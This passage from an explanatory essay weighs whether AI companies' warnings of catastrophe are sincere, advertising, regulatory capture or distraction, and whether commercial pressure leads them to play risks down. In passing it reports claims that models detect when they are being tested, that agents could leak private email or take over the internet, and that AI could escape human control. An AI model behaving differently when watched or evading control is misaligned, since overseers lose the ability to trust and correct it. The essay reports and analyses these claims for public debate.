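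Some of the industry's harshest critics dislike this argument. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, worry that critics who dismiss AI as a con, or warnings of doom as advertising, will fail to understand what the technology is already doing, including its part in a jobs crisis and in decisions to revoke people's visas.

### Rules that only large companies can meet

The claim of regulatory capture concerns lawmakers more than investors. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Lee (2025) reports in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saying he was "deeply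 afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Sacks's charge depends on a chain of events. Frightened voters demand rules, and lawmakers who know little about AI turn to the largest developers for advice. The lawmakers then write rules requiring audits, tests and paperwork that cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $2 million audit would be a trivial expense for a company that has just raised $81 billion, but it could bankrupt a start-up with ten employees. The large company benefits overall if losing those competitors is worth more to it than what it spends on compliance.

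The most plausible part of this chain is lawmakers' dependence on the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources. Lawmakers who realise they don't understand AI ask experts, many of whom work for those companies. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that one-sided alarm about an unfamiliar technology can shift the political agenda towards controls, which gives lobbyists a chance to shape the new rules in their favour.

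*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a law that benefits Anthropic and also protects the public is not capture, and neither is a bad law that lawmakers wrote without help from companies. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to show that the rule is bad for the public. Whether a rule meant to prevent loss of control is bad for the public depends partly on how great the risk is.

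Most people who talk about regulatory capture in AI mean what the economist George Stigler described in 1971, when established companies support strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes companies succeeding in weakening rules. The experts they interviewed in early 2024 worried more about this second kind of capture. They came from government, universities, think tanks and other organisations, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all, but most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

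Only three interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert doubted that it mattered. One said that developers had not yet built successful businesses and so had no market position to protect, which is a weaker argument now than it was then. Another said that regulatory barriers are irrelevant when training a single model costs a billion dollars, because the expense already keeps newcomers out. This objection is stronger, but it applies less to start-ups that build on other companies' models. A former congressional staffer described how the capture claim could still hold. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up.

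Companies can capture policymakers directly by lobbying them, donating to them, offering them jobs, controlling the information they receive or impressing them with expertise and status. They can also do so indirectly, through academics, journalists and others who influence policymakers. In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts pointed to agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss and how. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in ten. These counts reflect which routes the experts thought important and don't measure how much any of them changed policy.

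Warnings of catastrophe would help companies mainly through agenda-setting. A company can hold a workshop for officials on which dangers deserve attention, or publish its own safety policy and hope that lawmakers copy it. Experts worried about this with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. But many of the messages the experts described were arguments against regulation. Companies told policymakers that America had to win an arms race with China, or that safety rules would hold back innovation.

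AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* draws lessons about preventing capture from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The comparison fits companies that fight regulation better than companies that issue warnings, because tobacco companies became notorious for denying that their product killed people.

Sacks has a financial interest of his own, because venture capitalists lose money when regulation makes the start-ups they invest in less profitable. For this reason, Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere. A company or investor that wants fewer rules can use the accusation to discredit a rival that asks for more.

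### Present harms and limited attention

The distraction hypothesis could explain why a company might prefer people to discuss extinction rather than more embarrassing subjects, such as copyright, biased software or the electricity that data centres use. Lawmakers, journalists and researchers have limited time, and if they spend more of it on extinction, they may spend less on these problems. The problems can cost companies money now, through lawsuits and new laws, whereas a rule about superintelligence might cost them nothing for years.

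*Brainrot* (2026), a paper about addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, compares choosing which risks to tackle first to medical triage, and argues that company-led safety initiatives strongly influence the order. Other critics point to different neglected harms. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers environmental damage the greater threat, while Jones mentions copyright theft and bias as well. Anyone testing the hypothesis has to specify which of these harms people would otherwise have paid attention to.

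People can also focus on the future without any company steering them. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel criticises progressive academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology. He says they often choose to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use and which has not yet hurt anyone.

The hypothesis assumes that extinction risk and present harms compete for attention. But people who become afraid of AI might take more interest in everything it does, including its present harms. Some experiments have tested this.

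Executives have also warned about harms much nearer than extinction. In January 2026 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A company trying to distract the public from near-term harms would have little reason to say this.

Companies can also distract people without mentioning catastrophe. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies often treat demographic diversity in AI-generated text and images as the "holy grail" of ethics, although it was "not a sliver" of the problems they were creating. The researcher also said that heavy attention to text and image generation let police and military uses of AI go unnoticed. A company that wanted a safe topic for a hearing could choose either of these instead of human extinction.

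### Why sincere warnings can still sell

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI really do believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. He calls the warnings of Coxon, Amodei and others part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

In the weak version of the case against the companies, their warnings are sincere but also help them commercially. In the strong version, the warnings are insincere. Sacks comes close to saying this when he calls Anthropic's behaviour a strategy. So does Marx in the full headline of his article, which claims that the industry wants people to believe in the danger "So It Can Fill Its Pockets".

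Defenders of the companies often answer that people like Hubinger plainly believe what they say. If so, the strong version is wrong about Hubinger, but the weak version can still be true, because a sincere warning can also benefit the company.

A company can benefit from sincere people without telling them what to say. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies that support experts who already agree with them, "rather than paying them to change their view". The head of a think tank said that self-interested companies can co-opt someone else's sincere position, by accident or on purpose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator for AI, also notes that regulatory capture need not be corrupt.

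The weak version is easier to defend, but it supports fewer conclusions. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, so even if warnings help to sell AI, that would not be evidence that AI is safe. He still needs to show that the warnings increase sales or investment. Technology shares rose in the weeks after the open letters of 2023, for instance, but investors were already excited about ChatGPT.

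### What each claim predicts

The three claims lead to different expectations about how companies will behave.

| | Advertising claim | Capture claim | Distraction hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Companies that are raising money or launching a product | The largest developers, which can afford compliance staff | Companies that face lawsuits or bills over present harms |
| When | Before share sales, funding rounds and launches | While lawmakers are drafting rules | When a present harm is in the news or before a court |
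| To whom | Investors, business customers and the press | Lawmakers, officials and voters | Lawmakers, journalists and research funders |
| Laws they support | Any that make AI look powerful without delaying sales | Licences, costly tests and rules that copy what large companies already do | Rules for future systems, but not for copyright, privacy or energy use |

If the strong version is right, executives should also be calmer about the danger in private than they are in public.

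The timing of a warning is weak evidence that it is advertising, because AI companies raise money and launch products so often that almost any warning will come shortly before one or the other. Supporting the advertising claim would require showing that warnings are more frequent before these events than at other times. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model counts somewhat against the claim, because the company had already received the money from its share sale, although a listed company still has a reason to protect its share price.

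The details of a law are a better test of the capture claim. A rule that applies to every developer would hurt small companies most, as Sacks fears. But a company that used fear to hold back small competitors would have little reason to want a rule covering only the few companies with the most capable models, because it would spare nearly every start-up. Amodei's proposal would send outside evaluators only to frontier developers, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation. However, the limits Amodei wants on the rate of progress could protect the leading companies, especially if they also applied to any company trying to catch up.

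## The case that the warnings are sincere

In October 2026, five weeks after Coxon resigned, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to everyone who treats the warnings as advertising, regulatory capture or a distraction. Many debates about AI are hard to resolve, he wrote, but this one isn't, because all of these stories are "clearly false". He gave three reasons:

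- AI experts who don't work for big companies are just as worried as those who do.
- Company leaders "were giving the exact same warnings before they had AI companies".
- As commercial plots, the schemes would be "incredibly dumb".

To show that outsiders share the fear, Alexander cites a survey of researchers and scientists such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. If people with nothing to sell are afraid, an executive may be afraid for the same reasons. But that doesn't rule out a profit motive, because an executive who wanted to use fear to attract business would do well to choose a danger that respected scientists already feared.

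Calling the plot dumb is understandable, since few companies tell customers, voters and regulators that their product might kill them. The plot would also need many accomplices. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that in July nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to regulate the technology and slow it down. But companies sometimes act foolishly, and Altman evidently thought fear could sell, since he accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing over its Mythos model. Alexander's case therefore depends heavily on whether the leaders believed in the danger before they could profit from it.

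### What company leaders said early on

On 27 October 2013, Amodei joined a long discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on making superhuman AI safe. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and OpenAI did not yet exist. MIRI (2014) later published a summary and an edited transcript. According to Alexander, Amodei first discussed superintelligence destroying humanity at this meeting.

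Amodei took the subject seriously, but he was one of the sceptics present. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, then covers the universe in smiley faces once it has the power. Amodei and another guest, Jacob Steinhardt, found this kind of failure implausible. In MIRI's transcript, Amodei objects that a machine able to make people smile would need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy, so it would be strange for its goal to be so crude. He suggests that many AIs capable of ending the world would first fail because of mistakes about how the world works. When the discussion turns to an AI that only answers questions but might be tricking its users, he replies that "we always have the ability to just shut it off".

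Amodei did agree that a powerful AI could in principle pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips. He also said that a system seemed dangerous if its plans depended on how people would respond to it. But these are hardly the "exact same warnings" that he gave in September 2026, when he worried that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year. The transcript shows that he was interested in the danger before he could make money from it, but it doesn't show that he was alarmed.

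AI improved enormously over those years, which could explain why Amodei's fear grew, though a cynic could point to his growing stake in AI. He was already working on safety while his employer was still a non-profit. In July 2017 he gave an interview to the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, published as *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). In passages that Alexander quotes, Amodei said heworked mainly on safety, in a team that so far had two members, and hoped to persuade other organisations developing AI to cooperate. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to get ahead. 80,000 Hours pointed out in its notes to the episode that OpenAI was "not a business".

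*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), another interviewer's notes from the same month, records his view that the most valuable safety research also helps solve AI's current problems. Someone trying to distract people from those problems would be unlikely to say this.

Amodei's concern also shaped what he did inside OpenAI. In 2017 he hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed to executives that AI labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's 2026 plan for companies and governments to coordinate resembles the one his own adviser presented nine years earlier, at a meeting with no customers or lawmakers to impress. Critics who allege capture could answer that a coalition of leading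 labs would keep newcomers out, but that objection to the plan wouldn't show that Amodei was pretending to be afraid.

The other founders' records vary. In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, although he had already invested in the AI company DeepMind. Demis Hassabis fits Alexander's claim less well. He co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010 and signed the public statement on extinction thirteen years later.

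### What Coxon gave up

People usually find a claim more credible when making it harms the speaker's interests. This is called a statement against interest, and resigning from a well-paid job over safety is a good example.

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though she notes that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make decisions about superintelligence alone.

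Mills (2026) interviewed Coxon for *Scoop* the day after he resigned from Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Alexander writes that Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars, but Mills reports no sum. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so he could benefit if frightening people makes AI companies more valuable, although he had just publicly accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

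Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably already received their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. According to Alexander, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million.

People who leave can still gain attention or a new career. Coxon had been in his job for four months, and his resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time Mills published her interview. Kokotajlo went on to start a non-profit that warns about AI. But Coxon could not have known that his post would spread so widely, and if he had wanted both fame and money, he could have waited two months and resigned with his shares.

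He is also more believable because he accused Anthropic of less than someone inventing a scandal probably would have. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what competitive pressure would lead it to do in future.

### What his colleagues said

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, did more than put the chance of extinction above 10%. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find one. In a follow-up quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he said that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. (Scripps News got his estimate backwards, reporting it as under 10%.)

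It's hard to read these posts as advertising. A business customer might be impressed by AI powerful enough to be dangerous, but probably not by a supplier that doesn't know how to control a future version of it. Anthropic also did little to promote the posts. It declined to comment, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. When CNN asked about the posts, the company pointed to Hubinger's more reassuring follow-up.

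Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers at the companies choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Insincere executives would be calmer in private than in public. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check his account.

Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on how people can supervise highly capable AI, gave some support to Coxon's account. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that more senior employees are generally more concerned, and that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely.

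### Sincere people can be wrong

Honest, well-informed people can disagree about AI, as Amodei and Yudkowsky did in their 2013 conversation. Amodei thought developers could plausibly build a system that answered questions without pursuing goals of its own, while Yudkowsky thought this would be extremely hard. There is no reason to suspect either of lying, but their sincerity does not settle which of them was right.

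Defenders of the warnings can reply that they only brought up sincerity because critics had accused the companies of dishonesty. Staff at these companies also see things that outsiders don't. Coxon told Mills that AI models now detect when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Other researchers can test that claim, but no test of today's models could confirm Hubinger's 10%, which he offered as a personal view about systems that do not exist yet.

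### Why so many people at AI companies agree

The number of worried people at AI companies is less impressive than it looks, because some of them joined or founded those companies out of worry. Scripps News reports that OpenAI employees who were concerned about the company's approach to safety left to start Anthropic. In 2023, a commenter on Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* complained that the frontrunners in the race to build human-level AI "are all AI Safety companies".

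Suppose one AI engineer in ten thinks AI could easily kill everyone, and a company recruits only from that group. Everyone there will agree about the danger, but an outsider can learn from this only whom the company hired. Actual hiring is nowhere near that strict, but selection could explain some of what Coxon and Marks reported. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, but that people at Anthropic understood them well. The two companies build similar technology, so the difference may come from who chose to work at each. Senior staff may be more concerned because they know more, as Marks's readers might assume, or because the most worried people joined first and have since been promoted.

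Some people took jobs at AI companies because they already feared AI. They did not invent that fear to help their employer, which supports the view that their warnings are sincere. But it also makes those warnings weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because the companies attracted people who already believed it was. People who consider the warnings sincere can also point to worried scientists who never worked for these companies, although researchers who worry about AI may be more eager to speak about it than those who don't.

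### Whether money makes the belief easier to hold

Even honest people more readily accept ideas that suit them. The most convenient belief for someone at Anthropic is probably that AI is dangerous enough to need a careful company, but not so dangerous that the company should stop building it. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify continuing to build AI. Marks, who still works at Anthropic, said that developers continue despite the risk partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals.

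*What just happened?*, an essay critical of the AI safety movement, argues that many of the movement's supporters accepted arguments about how to make advanced AI go well but almost never objected when others misused those arguments. It also argues that, until recently, these supporters seldom criticised AI companies.

The defenders' best argument is that people who earn high salaries building AI would be more comfortable believing it was safe. Self-interest therefore doesn't explain their fear well, though it explains quite well why they think their own company should keep going. For that reason, Amodei's warning that agents could take over the internet deserves less suspicion than his view that stopping development is infeasible and undesirable.

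### What sincerity does to the motive argument

Sacks's accusation of a "strategy based on fear-mongering" literally means that Anthropic uses fear to win favourable rules. If he also means that Amodei made up the fear, he has to explain why Amodei was already working on safety at a non-profit in 2017. The strong version of the motive argument is therefore very hard to believe about Amodei, and even harder to believe about Coxon, given the shares he lost. Their behaviour doesn't show that every executive who has signed a statement about extinction is sincere.

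Alexander goes too far in calling all three of the critics' stories false. His evidence is about motives, but the weak version of each story is about the warnings' effects. Even if the witnesses at a Senate hearing on superintelligence are sincere, the hearing takes up an afternoon that could have gone to copyright.

A company can also choose which of its employees' honest beliefs to publicise, and when. International Business Times reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that Coxon's and Hubinger's posts had shocked her. But she also said some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approached their share listings. Her suspicion is more plausible for a company's official announcements than for a resignation that its press office declined to discuss.

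Serazio likewise thinks the industry's sales pitch has become more frenzied as the economics of AI have become more precarious. But the July break-ins that same year gave people who had feared such things for a decade their own reasons to speak up.

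## The case that business pressure leads companies to play the risk down

Most companies that sell a dangerous product try to make it look safe. Some critics think AI companies do the same, and that business pressure distorts the debate mainly by making them understate the risks. Coxon complained that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a related argument in a June 2024 open letter. According to Time, they wrote that all AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

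### What a company risks by being frank

A company that calls its product dangerous may prompt regulation. On 14 September 2026, President Trump, who opposes such rules, asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He meant to mock the business sense of executives such as Amodei and Altman. But if regulation is that costly, most companies would keep quiet about any danger that might lead to it, and the few executives who warn of danger probably mean what they say.

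Disclosing a risk can also cost a company money in court. If a developer announces that its agent sometimes copies private email to strangers, a customer whose email leaks can quote the announcement to the judge. But a company that hid a known danger is usually in a worse position than one that disclosed it, so the company's lawyers may find it safest if staff don't investigate too closely or don't write down what they suspect.

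Customers and investors want reassurance too. On the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown, US technology shares slumped because investors feared that spending on AI would slow. Shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that run most AI models, fell 3.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors were reacting more to the prospect of fewer chip sales than to the danger of AI. Still, a chief executive watching those prices would have learned that talk of slowing down can cost shareholders money.

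Competition makes it harder to admit that a product isn't ready. If a safety team finds a problem a week before a launch and needs three months to fix it, a rival may take customers during the delay. Managers can give the public too rosy a picture without lying, by choosing the more comforting of two plausible readings of the test results.

Two people who left OpenAI in 2024 criticized its approach to safety. Jan Leike, who had jointly led its team on controlling AI much smarter than people, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years but disbanded it after one year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said the company was "recklessly racing" to be first to build human-level AI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its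 record of providing the safest and most capable systems, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also limit what their staff say. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. According to a Vox report quoted in Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares they had already earned. At a start-up like OpenAI, those shares were often worth more than an employee's salary.

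Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in 2024. In an internet forum thread where simeon_c suggested that donors compensate him, Kokotajlo put the equity he gave up at about 85% of his family's net worth, meaning they lost $85 for every $15 they kept. He wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was also still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

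Vox published its report on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents that, according to Gizmodo, suggested he did know. Altman had signed company papers from April 2023 that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. Executives sign many things they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that he lied. But OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

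The documents also showed that OpenAI had pushed people hard to sign, in two cases giving the employee seven days. When one man hired a lawyer instead of signing, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and warned that it could exclude him from future share sales. That threat was nearly as serious, because OpenAI was private and staff could generally sell their shares only when the company arranged a sale.

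On 23 May, OpenAI gave way and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement clauses. It also promised to drop such clauses from its standard exit paperwork. The release excluded agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes it as covering "a majority" of past employees.

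Some former staff remained angry, and in April 2025 a group of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to want corroboration of his claim.

The exit agreements show that a leading AI company used money to discourage criticism. They don't show that it was hiding any particular danger, since the promise covered all criticism, not only criticism about safety. But the agreements did make the public record lopsided, because former staff could praise OpenAI freely and risked losing a lot of money if they criticised it. If a journalist heard no complaints from former staff in 2023, that was only weak evidence that they had none.

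When some of these people spoke out in June 2024, Platformer warned that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in their main press interview was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that other agreements still prevented the group from saying more. Outsiders can't tell whether that is right or whether the group had little more to reveal.

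### Whistleblower protection by late 2026

The June 2024 letter called for a "right to warn" the public about AI without fear of reprisal. California has since granted part of that right through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Under the Act, frontier developers may not use contracts or punishment to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can deal with it. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and causes mass casualties or enormous damage. The largest developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

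This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it doesn't cover statements to journalists or the public. Coxon worked on training models and announced his fears on X, so the Act would probably not have helped him. He needed it less than Kokotajlo did because, as he told Mills, he left before any of his Anthropic equity vested.

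From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Those protections can cover public statements in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. But an engineer who fears a future model may struggle to name a rule that anyone has broken.

### Executives and officials who dismiss the danger

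Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles on 14 September when Trump phoned him, and he put the call on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that the dangers of AI were a hoax, and Huang replied that the president had seen through the complexities of the issue.

Huang's position was milder than Trump's. He called Coxon courageous and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He objected to predictions of catastrophe as "not grounded in science", and said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. According to Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, he added that AI companies could pause voluntarily "if they feel that their company is out of control". That suggestion overlooks competitive pressure, which is why Amodei wants companies to slow down together.

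Nvidia has gained more than any other company from the construction of AI data centres, so Huang has an obvious interest in seeing it continue. A slowdown might hurt Nvidia more than it would hurt Anthropic, because Anthropic could keep charging for its existing models, while Nvidia depends on customers buying more chips.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was known as a sceptic of AI risk by 2018. One observer speculated that year that he wanted people to think of software as "always friendly and tame", because the idea that computers are inherently risky could badly damage his business and his future. Nobody has shown that this was his reason, but Facebook did have a motive to play down risks from computers, since it was under attack for spreading fake news and influencing elections. He has more at stake now that Meta is a frontier AI developer.

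In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." That view suited Meta, which wanted to release its models freely. He left in late 2025 to found a start-up that is developing an alternative to the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The company benefits if investors agree with him that those models are a dead end.

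Trump went further than any of them. In a series of posts on 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", compared it with the investigation into his 2016 campaign's ties to Russia, and named himself the "Hoax Buster". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump's stake is political. NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* notes that he has made data centres central to his economic plans. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that Trump now regards the AI boom as his own achievement and sees calls for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. However, most Americans oppose new data centres, and Trump attacked the warnings weeks before the midterm elections, so winning votes may not have been his only motive.

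Trump was also less consistent than his posts suggest. He told Huang's audience that "we have to be a little bit careful" and boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a gentler interpretation. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports Johnson's explanation that the hoax is the claim that everyone will be dead in ten years.

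Johnson's version is easier to defend, but hardly anyone makes the claim he rejects. Even someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate can think that people will probably survive. An unlikely danger can still be real, which is why people buy fire insurance.

Trump's allies also question the motives of people who warn about AI. Basu reports that David Sacks has blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. As Coxon's warning spread, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the reaction was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and to competition from open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run.

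### The comparison with tobacco

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, raised the possibility of this kind of politics in his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*. He separates scepticism meant to improve understanding of a subject from "politicized skepticism", which is meant to achieve something else, such as preventing regulation, though the same statement can serve both purposes.

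His main precedent is the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, as evidence linked smoking to cancer, the industry promoted the idea that the science was unresolved and that governments should therefore leave cigarettes alone. Doubt was enough to delay action, so companies didn't have to prove that smoking was safe. Industries and opponents of regulation later used the same strategy on acid rain and global warming.

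Baum gives several reasons why the strategy might work even better for AI:

- Nobody can study superintelligence directly, because it doesn't exist yet, so doubt about it may last longer than doubt about cigarettes did.
- Many of the best-informed experts build the technology. Baum compares this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.
- Sincere sceptics are already common in computer science, and a company could promote their views without paying anyone to change their mind.
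- Some of the companies run the search engines and social networks where people look for information.

In 2018 Baum found only hints of this. A survey of 45 projects to build human-level AI had found just two that dismissed concerns about the risks. Sceptics mostly avoided personal attacks, and one who had quoted a comparison between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Donald Trump later apologised for it. The tone had changed by September 2026, when Trump was calling AI's opponents "Treasonists" and "Traitors".

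The comparison with tobacco companies fits Huang and Trump better than it fits Anthropic. Huang profits from a product, doubts the science behind the warnings and resists the idea that governments need to slow it down. Tobacco companies publicly denied that cigarettes caused cancer and concealed their own research on it, and none of their chief executives published essays asking the industry to sell fewer cigarettes. Amodei and Altman, by contrast, say openly that AI could escape human control.

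Doubt was also less reasonable in the tobacco case, because scientists could compare lung cancer rates in smokers and non-smokers. There are no known cases of a civilisation building superintelligence from which to estimate the risk. Someone who doubts Hubinger's 10% therefore has better grounds than a tobacco executive had in 1965, and deserves a reply that addresses AI directly.

Baum also considered the opposite tactic, in which a company expresses concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. A company might also promote the safety of its own designs while raising doubts about its rivals'.

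### Alarm about the future, reassurance about today

A company can warn about AI in general and still understate the risk of what it is selling now, because the two warnings affect its business very differently. Altman can say that superintelligence might one day escape control without customers asking for refunds, but if OpenAI says that its current agent might leak a customer's files, some customers will cancel and a regulator may make inquiries.

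In May 2024, Leike accused OpenAI of putting products before safety. Greg Brockman replied for himself and Altman that the company had "raised awareness of the risks and opportunities" of human-level AI. This was true, but it didn't answer Leike's complaint about how OpenAI was treating safety that year. Altman had also told Congress in 2023 that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, at a time when OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from saying anything similar about the company.

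Much of the companies' conduct in 2026 doesn't fit this pattern. Anthropic limited access to Mythos and disclosed break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed, and OpenAI reported on the email scripts. All three actions concerned existing systems and gave customers a reason to hesitate.

Being calm about today's models and frightened of tomorrow's isn't necessarily dishonest either. Hubinger describes his own view this way, and a careful person might share it if AI is improving quickly. There is more reason for suspicion when a company describes future dangers in detail but won't publish the test results for the model it is about to release.

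### Sceptics can be sincere too

People who defend Amodei's sincerity point out that he worried about AI before he had a company to promote. Similar evidence should count in favour of sceptics' sincerity. LeCun has kept his views after changing employers, and Baum found that most of the sceptics he described had no apparent ties to industry.

Many computer scientists also have an honest reason for doubt. AI researchers made grand predictions in the field's early decades, failed to deliver, and lost much of their funding in periods known as "AI winters". Those who lived through one may distrust talk of superintelligence as a result. Baum notes that the same history also gives researchers a selfish motive for doubt, since they may fear losing their grants after another round of broken promises. Researchers themselves may not know which reason influences them more.

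Huang may likewise believe what he said in Los Angeles. Decades of selling computer chips would probably make him optimistic about computers. His interest in Nvidia's sales is a good reason to check his claim that the predictions are unscientific, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

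## What experts believe, inside and outside the industry

Many AI researchers who don't work for OpenAI or Anthropic also think AI could end in catastrophe. In the largest regular survey of the field, about half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. But their estimates vary widely, and the survey seems to have included too few employees of frontier developers to show whether insiders worry more than outsiders.

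### The survey of 1,580 researchers

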